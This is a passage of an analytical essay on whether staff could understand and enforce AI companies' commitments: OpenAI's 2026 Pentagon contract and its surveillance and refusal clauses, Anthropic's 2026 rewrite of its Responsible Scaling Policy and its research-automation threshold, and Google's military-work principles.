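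Staff and the public learned about other parts of the deal piecemeal over the weekend. Altman took questions on X on Saturday night, and Mulligan explained there that by "applicable law" OpenAI meant the law at the time of signing, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon as Employees Wait in Limbo* reported. Noam Brown, a well-known OpenAI researcher, addressed a central question about the contract's scope. He posted that it did not cover intelligence work under Title 50 of the US Code, the part of federal law that governs most spying and covert action. Brown cited Mulligan, an OpenAI executive, as his source, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*.

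Explanations of that kind are only as reliable as the person giving them. When someone asked on X whether the Pentagon could collect or analyse commercially available data on a large scale, Mulligan answered that it had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) called this false and pointed to a declassified government report from 2022 that describes the practice. Mulligan had also said during the weekend's questions that OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". Engineers could have come away with either answer, depending on which post they saw.

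### The two surveillance clauses

On Monday 2 March, Altman announced new contract language in an X post he had originally written as a message to staff, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. He admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it.

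OpenAI described the new text as an addition, so the February wording presumably still stands beside it. The table compares the two.

| Point | Wording published on 28 February | Wording added on 2 March | Outside readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | "For intelligence activities" | No such limit | The new text seems broader. |
| Forbidden act | "unconstrained monitoring" | "domestic surveillance", explained as "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" | Better on its face, but a government lawyer could give "surveillance" a narrow technical meaning (Carson). |
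| Data | "private information" | Includes "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" | If the Pentagon acts in good faith, this goes further than current law (Carson). |
| State of mind | None mentioned | "intentionally" and "deliberate" | The qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" (Tillipman). |
| Link to the law | "as consistent with these authorities" | "Consistent with applicable laws" | The government interprets those laws (Tillipman). |
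| Form of the promise | "shall not be used" | "shall not", then "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit" | Weaker than a plain "This limitation prohibits" (Carson). |

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, is not a neutral judge because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. His comments appear in full in thezvi's post *A Tale of Three Contracts*. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Lawfare, 2026) that the decisive issue is who has the authority to interpret the words.

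The biggest improvement is that the March text explicitly mentions commercial data. US agencies can legally buy location records and browsing histories from data brokers, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of a person's life. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) pointed out that the February clause covered only Americans' private information, which left out the bulk public data that worried Anthropic. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the March text "a significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons.

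But the new clause might not apply when the military acquires Americans' data incidentally. Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist, gives an example in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026). US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the military acquired the movements of 980,000 Americans without having set out to track any of them. The government usually calls this incidental collection, and on that view the tracking was neither intentional nor deliberate.

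Suppose one of OpenAI's engineers with a security clearance sees an analyst ask the model to search such a dataset for people who visited a certain foreign city, and the results include some Americans. Under the February wording, the engineer would have to decide whether purchased data is "private information" and whether a search with a stated purpose is "unconstrained". Under the March wording, she knows that purchased data counts, but she has to know whether the analyst meant to find Americans, and the query may not show that.

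Carson suggested other ways an unscrupulous Pentagon lawyer might get around the clause. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the clause cites, defines surveillance as intercepting communications, so analysing purchased records might not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" might require watching someone over time, in which case a single search for everyone who had gone to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York would be neither. Carson did not predict that the Pentagon would argue this, and said that one can usually trust people in intelligence work to act in good faith.

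Lawyers also disagreed about OpenAI's claim that the contract holds the Pentagon to the law as it stood at signing. Bullock thought the contract did seem to do this for surveillance law, but that the Pentagon could still change its own policies on autonomous weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, calls OpenAI's interpretation "highly non-standard". The extract gives a version date for only one of the authorities it cites, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

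Engineers can't be expected to settle questions that specialists disagree on, but OpenAI could tell them how its lawyers interpret "surveillance" and "intentionally", and what to do with a query like the one above. A short list of worked examples would help them more than another clause.

### Who makes the operational decisions

At another all-hands meeting, on Tuesday 3 March, employees could question Altman for the first time since the deal. He repeated that rushing it had been a mistake and told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions". NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, which carries Bloomberg's report, explains that the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI on what the technology could do but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. Altman said an employee might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of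 the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*, which took the quotation from ABC News.

This was the plainest statement about authority that staff had heard, and it can be reconciled with what Altman had told them on Friday. OpenAI decides in general what its models will refuse to do, and the Pentagon decides which missions to carry out. Their authority overlaps when a model refuses a request during a mission. If the Pentagon considers the request lawful, it would see the refusal as interference with an operation, while OpenAI would see it as a technical safeguard.

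Tillipman asks whether OpenAI's control over its safety stack or the Pentagon's right to all lawful uses would prevail in that case. The answer isn't in the published extract. In a January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work, which suggests the Pentagon would want its right to prevail. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", which sounds more like bargaining power than a contractual right. He also expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

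Altman had made a firmer promise during the questions on X. He pledged not to conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). An engineer who remembered both statements would know that the company must not second-guess the Pentagon's operations, but that it would refuse to conduct mass surveillance whatever the law allowed. She wouldn't know who at OpenAI decides whether an operation counts as mass surveillance, or whether she should report it to that person if she saw one that might.

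OpenAI also says the department "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services without a new agreement. It has not published a clause to that effect, and Carson told The Intercept he did not believe there was one. Laperruque considers the exclusion meaningful if it holds, but asks what happens when intelligence officers serve in a joint task force, or when an excluded agency asks another part of the department to run a search for it. OpenAI's engineers at the Pentagon may well be the first people at the company to learn of such requests.

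### The proposal for independent lawyers

Some employees wanted lawyers from outside OpenAI to review the contract. Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, posted that she wanted "independent legal counsel" to analyse the new language (Gold, *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*). She later shared analyses from both sides, including one that called the language "weasel" wording. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes a wider proposal from staff and independent analysts for outside lawyers to review the full contract and share their analysis with concerned employees.

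There seems to be no public report that OpenAI adopted it. The company may have arranged something similar in private.

OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing the whole contract because the system is classified. Bullock agreed that it made some sense for a defence contractor to keep such a document private, but he hoped employees could see more of it than the public. The proposal would have avoided this problem, because a lawyer with the right clearance could read the contract and report conclusions without releasing the text. The lawyer could have told staff whether the contract includes the NSA exclusion and OpenAI's control over its safeguards, and whether any unpublished clause weakens the published ones.

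A legal opinion would have helped less with words like "intentionally", since Bullock, Carson and Tillipman read the same sentences and gave such words different weight. A lawyer hired by OpenAI would also normally owe loyalty to the company, so employees might trust the opinion less. Leaders could reasonably worry about leaks too, since Altman's memos and remarks to staff had reached reporters within days. These are reasons to design the arrangement carefully, but they don't seem strong enough to reject it, particularly when Mulligan was already describing parts of the contract on social media.

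Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, thought only releasing the contract would be enough. He told The Intercept that OpenAI might know its red lines were "fake", or might interpret the contract differently from the Pentagon. Staff would find the second possibility harder to guard against, because the people briefing them could be sincere.

### The documents on "minimal refusal rates"

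In September 2026 The Intercept published a contract document that the Pentagon had released in a public records lawsuit. The document seemed to contradict what staff had heard about refusals. It describes "OpenAI Mission Models", which are designed for national security and have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI's required work included refining such models. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, who thought "minimal refusal rates" probably meant a model with few or no safeguards.

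OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI."

However, the government changed its account of whether the document was final. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, shows that OpenAI agreed that day to some version of the document. The government's lawyer first told The Intercept that the released version was final. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that answer, and some days later said that the document was not final and that the correct one would follow.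 The version that OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the Pentagon blacked out its entire text.

The denials may well be true. Both parties to the contract made them, OpenAI's was specific, and government offices do sometimes release the wrong documents. If they are true, OpenAI deserves credit because its negotiators noticed a bad clause and had it removed. But it would also mean that the Pentagon had asked for models that rarely refuse about three weeks before Altman assured staff that the Pentagon would not force a model to comply. Employees who knew about the request could have asked better questions at that meeting, such as whether the assurance was in writing.

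For several days, even the government's lawyer, who had access to the files, could not say for certain which version of the contract was in force, and an ordinary engineer at OpenAI had much less information.

### Why the wording stayed loose

Shoker thinks the vagueness preserves "optionality" for a company's leaders. If a policy doesn't quite prohibit a use, leaders can accept a contract later without openly reversing themselves. She also calls the public descriptions "vague by design", though she presents this as her opinion, based only on public reporting.

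The events of January 2024 fit her account well. OpenAI replaced a flat ban with a general principle, declined to say how broadly the principle applied, and told The Intercept that it made the change partly so it could discuss national security work. It then gradually took on that work. The red line against using the technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" may be another example. Shoker suspects that the verb "direct" allows OpenAI's models to do other jobs inside such a weapon.

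The February 2026 agreement is harder to explain as an attempt by OpenAI to keep its options open. Altman admitted that haste caused some of its defects, and the phrase "all lawful purposes" came from the Pentagon. Within three days, OpenAI also made the surveillance clause more specific, which a company trying to keep every option open would have avoided. The two parties may also have left the wording ambiguous so that each could claim success to its own side. OpenAI could point to the mention of its red lines in the contract, and the Pentagon could point out that it had conceded nothing beyond the law.

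OpenAI says it kept its employees informed, and a good deal of evidence supports this. It briefed staff on the Anduril deal and held two all-hands meetings in five days over the Pentagon agreement. Between those meetings, Altman, Mulligan and Barak explained the agreement to worried colleagues in more detail, according to The Information. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist who publicly doubted that the deal was worth it, also said he was proud to work somewhere that let people speak their minds.

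But most of this information consisted of leaders' descriptions, and it often came late. Several employees read about the 2024 change in the press. In 2026, employees heard the terms hours before the deal and saw an extract the day after. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, a member of technical staff who worked on robotics, resigned over how the company had handled the deal. OpenAI can fairly say that it told staff what it was doing, but it has not shown that it gave them enough information to check a particular use against the rules.

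### Which questions went unanswered

None of the five questions about a commitment had a full public answer by September 2026. Staff knew roughly what the Pentagon contract prohibits, apart from the disputed words. They knew less about whom it covers, because the exclusion of intelligence agencies rests on a reported assurance. They could not tell which version of the law would apply if the law changed. They also could not rule out exceptions, since Bullock and others could not judge the published clauses without the rest of the contract.

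OpenAI's statements are weakest on who decides doubtful cases. Altman told staff that the Pentagon makes operational decisions, and OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safety stack. Staff can't tell from either statement who would rule on a request that the Pentagon considers lawful but an engineer thinks crosses a red line. OpenAI could name that person without publishing any of the contract.

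Employees with clearances, or those who asked the right colleague, may know all the answers. The public evidence can't rule this out, partly because so much of it comes from anonymous sources. Bloomberg's and ABC's accounts of the 3 March meeting each rely on one unnamed person, possibly the same one. CNBC obtained a partial transcript, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems*. The transcript makes the quotations more reliable, but Altman may have explained in the missing parts how an engineer should raise a concern.

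Anonymous sources are even weaker evidence of how widespread the confusion was. WIRED reported that most employees were unsure about Azure, but it did not base this on a survey, and someone who talks to a reporter may mainly know colleagues who share the same worries. An employee who had asked the legal team in 2023 and learned that Azure was exempt would have had little reason to call a journalist. The reports are good evidence that some staff could not tell what the ban covered, but not of what share of the staff that was or how many of them had tried to find out.

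## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy

OpenAI's employees could not read most of the Pentagon contract, so some confusion about it was inevitable. Anthropic, by contrast, has published every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, yet people who had read it closely disagreed about whether it obliged the company to stop building a dangerous model. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed what many of them had taken to be its main promise.

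### How the policy worked before 2026

In the early versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to introducing stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model reached a certain level of capability, for example in biology. It sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

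These commitments implied a duty to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could keep that commitment only by pausing the model's training or deployment. The sentence makes no exception for competitors' actions.

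But Anthropic could amend the policy, and did so three times before the rewrite. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that some of these amendments loosened it. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Each amendment kept the conditional structure, so a reader could reasonably have expected later ones to do the same.

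The idea for scaling policies came partly from Holden Karnofsky, who developed it with the evaluation group METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. METR's first post on them suggested that companies include an escape clause in case less careful rivals got ahead. A company that invoked the clause was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe. Staff would then have known exactly when the promise had lapsed. Anthropic instead rewrote its policy before reaching the higher thresholds.

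### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research.

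The industry recommendations and Anthropic's own plan differ widely for models that could greatly speed up AI research. The recommendations call for security that would probably hold off well-resourced attackers, and for internal controls that even a company's chief executive could not easily get around. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep complete logs of its AI development, assess its models' behaviour systematically and get better at finding ways past its own safeguards.

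Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse and promises to maintain or improve them. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer and the process for reporting noncompliance. The main additions are Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared." It promises to grade its progress toward these goals openly.

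A duty to delay survives in an appendix on competitors, which was already part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). In the current wording, it applies in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
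- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does.

The first duty therefore doesn't apply when the race is close, and the second doesn't apply when even one competitor is careless. Many people would most want somebody to slow down in those conditions, but Anthropic thinks that is also when pausing alone would achieve least. A researcher at the company would rarely know enough about rivals to tell whether either condition held, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack that information too.

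Version 3.1, of 2 April, clarified that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic said this was already true under version 3.0.

Three more versions followed. In April, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, dated 8 July, was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December.

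Anthropic had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all employees who held regular clearance. Under the July changes, it promises them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. The company says it is growing and some of the information is too sensitive to circulate widely. That is reasonable, but the policy also relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer of them can now compare it with the unredacted report.

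### What people thought the old policy meant

On the day of the rewrite, Karnofsky posted his own views on an online forum. He acknowledged that readers could easily get the impression that the policy was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that Anthropic would be unable to act on a later change of mind. He held Anthropic responsible for that impression and wished the original policy had given less of it. In his view, the policy was always a first attempt that the company would revise, perhaps beyond recognition, and a voluntary pause was never one of its core goals. He works for Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he was conceding a point against the company.

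One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy did bind the company in this way. According to the commenter, the employees nearly always described it as an explicit commitment and said to hold Anthropic accountable for it. They mentioned that the company might revise the policy as it learned what worked, but never that the policy depended on other companies adopting similar ones. The commenter said Karnofsky was an exception and that his remarks had been clear and consistent.

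These are one person's recollections of private conversations, posted in a forum thread, and outsiders can't check them. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in accounts of this kind, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what, and he could not recall seeing such promises himself. He had mostly seen critics cite one remark by an Anthropic colleague, and that colleague said the critics had mischaracterised it.

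A participant who seems to be that colleague explained the remark in the thread. Somebody had complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, and the remark was a reply that it did, "right in the text". The participant said that whether Anthropic might later change the text was a separate question. The first commenter answered that it was the only question that mattered, because a pause had always really depended on whether the company's leaders thought it was a good idea.

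The two seem to have agreed about what the old policy required while it was in force, but they disagreed about how long anyone could rely on it. An employee who told a friend that "we have to pause if a model crosses this line" could have been describing the policy accurately, while the friend heard a promise that the rule would last.

Karnofsky noted that people disagree about what changed in 2026 because they had understood the policy's goals differently from the start. In 2023 he had welcomed such policies partly because people with very different estimates of the risk could support them. Eisenberg's account of strategic ambiguity would predict the later disagreement, but that doesn't mean anyone at Anthropic left the wording ambiguous on purpose.

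### The promise not to advance the frontier

The commenter had begun these conversations to ask employees about an older grievance, that Anthropic appeared to have broken a promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities. Many of them disputed that it had. As the commenter remembers it, they contrasted the scaling policy, which they called an explicit commitment, with any vaguer promises the company might have made about capabilities. Another participant wrote that Dario Amodei had told early investors that Anthropic would not advance the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models.

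If Amodei or others did say this, they seem to have said it aloud, and the words could have meant several things. Anthropic might have been promising not to release a model better than its rivals' best, not to publish research that would help others build stronger models, or not to speed up the field as a whole. It could keep one of these promises while breaking another. Without a text to consult, two employees who had heard the same remark might honestly disagree about whether a new model broke the promise.

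In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes leading the field as a trade-off rather than something to prohibit. The leading company can do more to pull others towards safer practices, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has made mistakes in balancing the two, and says it has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This would probably disappoint a researcher who joined to keep Anthropic behind the frontier, but not one who joined to build the best models.

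### The case for the rewrite

Karnofsky mainly argues that the old thresholds distorted the company's judgement. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. People generally understood those thresholds to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. Staff therefore had a reason to avoid concluding that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would have meant the company had to stop. He expects Risk Reports to be more honest because an unwelcome finding no longer has such drastic consequences.

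The evidence was often unclear enough for that pressure to matter. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models arrive before they finish. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

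However, Anthropic says that when it was unsure about a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution, as it did with ASL-3 in May 2025. So the old policy didn't always push staff towards a convenient answer. But ASL-3 was manageable for Anthropic, and Karnofsky was worried about levels that would be too burdensome to meet.

He also reports that some of the old requirements had confused people inside the company. Some staff took "ASL-3 security" to mean an achievable but modest goal, while others took it to mean an ambitious one that he thinks was out of reach. By contrast, the goal of making models hard to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons worked well. Because of this goal, many teams with different managers and priorities cooperated to build filters into the product, judge customers' requests for exemptions and make sure that partners ran the same filters. This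 is one insider's account, but it is useful evidence that a written commitment can guide engineers' daily work when they know what it requires.

GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### The case against it

Critics in the forum thread argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. They said that if Anthropic had meant the policy to depend on what other companies did, it could have written that down in 2023. One critic suggested that Anthropic should have said plainly that the document made no promises and that it was publishing it only for transparency.

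Karnofsky answered that revising the policy is far from easy. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025, and it took a year. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect.

A slow procedure protects staff to some extent, because those who hear of a proposed change have time to object, but the leadership and the board can still agree to drop a promise. Anthropic removed the duty before any model had made it hard to keep. That was more candid than waiting until the last moment, but it means nobody found out whether the company would have kept it. Karnofsky considered leaving the old policy in place until the company needed to depart from it. He thought this would not obviously have been wrong, but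 decided against it, partly because teams needed to know which safety work to prioritise.

Another commenter objected that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, not abandon the policy's conditional structure. The commenter said this structure had been the main attraction and that some people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky's request for specifics is fair, but few people record why they took a job, and unwritten promises of the kind Rousseau studied leave little evidence.

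### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The research threshold shows that a numerical rule can be hard to apply. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The second condition requires the company to observe or expect progress at double the old rate. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even faster acceleration.

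Under the policy, the rate of progress has doubled when one year brings as much improvement as two normal years. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times better algorithms, for a ninefold improvement, so a year at double the rate would bring roughly an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). A researcher who simply doubled nine to get 18 would declare the threshold crossed much too early.

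After version 3.1 defined the doubling more precisely, staff and others found another problem. AI tools might be greatly speeding up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Version 3.4 specifies that this would not count. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of July, has a section on changes to the policy, including this one.

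Specialists still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The August Risk Report estimated an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which saw a private version, calculated that the figures in it implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the private report, concluded from METR's public findings and the policy text that Anthropic had crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

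More information might not have settled the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the secret evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that it did not think the model had met the threshold but was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. He found no separate announcement on Anthropic's policy page or in its newsroom.

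An employee would have had difficulty working out what followed from Anthropic's declaration that the research threshold had been met. The duties to delay apply to a "highly capable" model that Anthropic has built or will build imminently, and the policy defines such a model as one that crosses the research threshold. But Anthropic had not identified a model that crossed it. The employee would need to ask whether the company now regarded some forthcoming model as highly capable, and how soon it expected to have it. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications".

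The announcement fits Karnofsky's argument that staff will more readily admit to crossing a threshold when the admission doesn't force a shutdown. But a company preparing risk disclosures for investors has other reasons to be frank, and critics can fairly reply that the admission was easier because it had so few consequences.

### Pauses and promises outside the policy

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and may lengthen the wait over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic delayed the first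 stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and notes that the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

Amodei described these steps as voluntary, so they are good evidence that a company can act cautiously under a flexible policy. They also mean that staff can't find all the rules in the scaling policy. The waiting period isn't in version 3.4, which was still in force two days later, so an engineer who wanted to use a new model in her research could follow the policy and still break the 14-day rule. Amodei hopes to formalise the steps over time.

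Anthropic had made an earlier commitment in the same way. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Part of their job is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments. Evaluators have since started work, and they might notice a breach that staff had missed or grown used to. To do so, they will need a complete list of the company's promises, including those made in essays.

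Amodei also gives a much broader assurance in the November essay. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that if Anthropic came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". He doesn't say what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion. Karnofsky has written a private document on when he thinks it would be right for one company to pause, and may publish a version of it. Even as one person's opinion, a public version would give staff something more definite to discuss than a general promise to stop.

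### Is the new policy easier to understand or enforce?

The answer differs from one part of the policy to another.

| Part of the policy | Easier to understand? | Easier to enforce? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to pause | Yes. Anthropic now states that it may continue without the strictest safeguards. | No. Continuing is a breach only in the two cases involving competitors. |
| Commitments about competitors | No. They depend on facts that few employees can know. | Hardly, for the same reason. |
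| Research threshold | Somewhat. Two revisions removed ambiguities, but experts still disagree about applying it. | No. Crossing it triggers few firm duties. |
| Risk Reports | Yes. They have a schedule and a list of required contents. | Yes for a late or incomplete report, much less for a poor one. |
| Roadmap goals | Yes, where a goal has a date and a measure. | Partly. Anthropic must disclose a missed goal, but missing it is not a breach. |

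A roadmap goal can be quite easy to check. In February 2026 Anthropic aimed to match, by 1 January 2027, all the participants in its bug bounty at finding ways past certain safeguards. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. A tester who doubted this could ask about that comparison.

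Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and any resulting plans for development or deployment, and the officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". An engineer who can't tell whether a rule covers her project therefore knows to ask the officer. But because the officer also helps make the decisions that the rules are supposed to limit, the engineer might want someone else to check the answer. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, but the review won't examine whether the results were safe.

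The law probably does little to enforce the scaling policy. Anthropic meets legal requirements such as California's through separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a breach of the scaling policy alone may not break the law.

The new text is easier to understand on the central question of pausing, but harder to enforce. In 2025, an employee could have pointed to a sentence that seemed to forbid the company from going ahead, though its leaders might then have changed it. An employee now knows that the policy allows the company to go ahead. If she thinks that is dangerous, she will usually have to argue that the decision is wrong instead of reporting that it breaks a rule.

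## Employees' letters and departure accounts

Employees who disagree with a company's decision sometimes say so publicly, in a joint letter or in an essay they publish after leaving. These documents contain the staff's own words, whereas much of what is known about OpenAI's February 2026 meetings comes from journalists and their unnamed sources. But people write them to persuade, and someone who demands that a company keep a promise may be guessing at what the promise covers.

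### Google's pledge of 2018

Google has argued with its own staff about military work for longer than any other large AI developer. In 2018 it was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms and weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help others to do so.

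Under that wording, an engineer asked to build a missile's guidance system would have known to refuse. The wording was much harder to apply to a general-purpose model or rented computing power, because neither has injury as its principal purpose, even if the customer is an army. The principles also covered what Google would not "design or deploy", and it wasn't obvious whether Google deploys a weapon when a customer builds one on its servers.

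Time magazine reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, had signed a letter in May about the company's contracts with military organisations. The signatories, about 5% of the lab's staff, argued that involvement with militaries went against the company's AI principles. They asked its leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons makers were using Google's cloud service, and to cut off any that were.

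The signers opposed military work, but their request for an investigation suggests that they didn't know who all the customers were. Google replied that it followed its principles and that its cloud contract with the Israeli government was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. That may have been accurate, but it described the purpose of one contract, and an engineer who wanted to check it would have needed to know how the customer used the service.

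In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. He later told an interviewer that the principles had not changed, because the fundamental test had always been whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. He added that the world had become more dangerous, that companies needed to work with governments, and that Google still had to respect international law and human rights.

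Employees can't use a standard of weighing benefits against harms the way they could have used the old list, though a careful committee might apply that standard well. In 2024 they could have pointed to a type of work that Google had said it would not do. A year later they would have had to show that Google had weighed the benefits and harms wrongly, usually without seeing the information its leaders had used. Hassabis may be right that the underlying test was the same, but the commitment still became harder for staff to understand.

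### What the letters of February 2026 asked for

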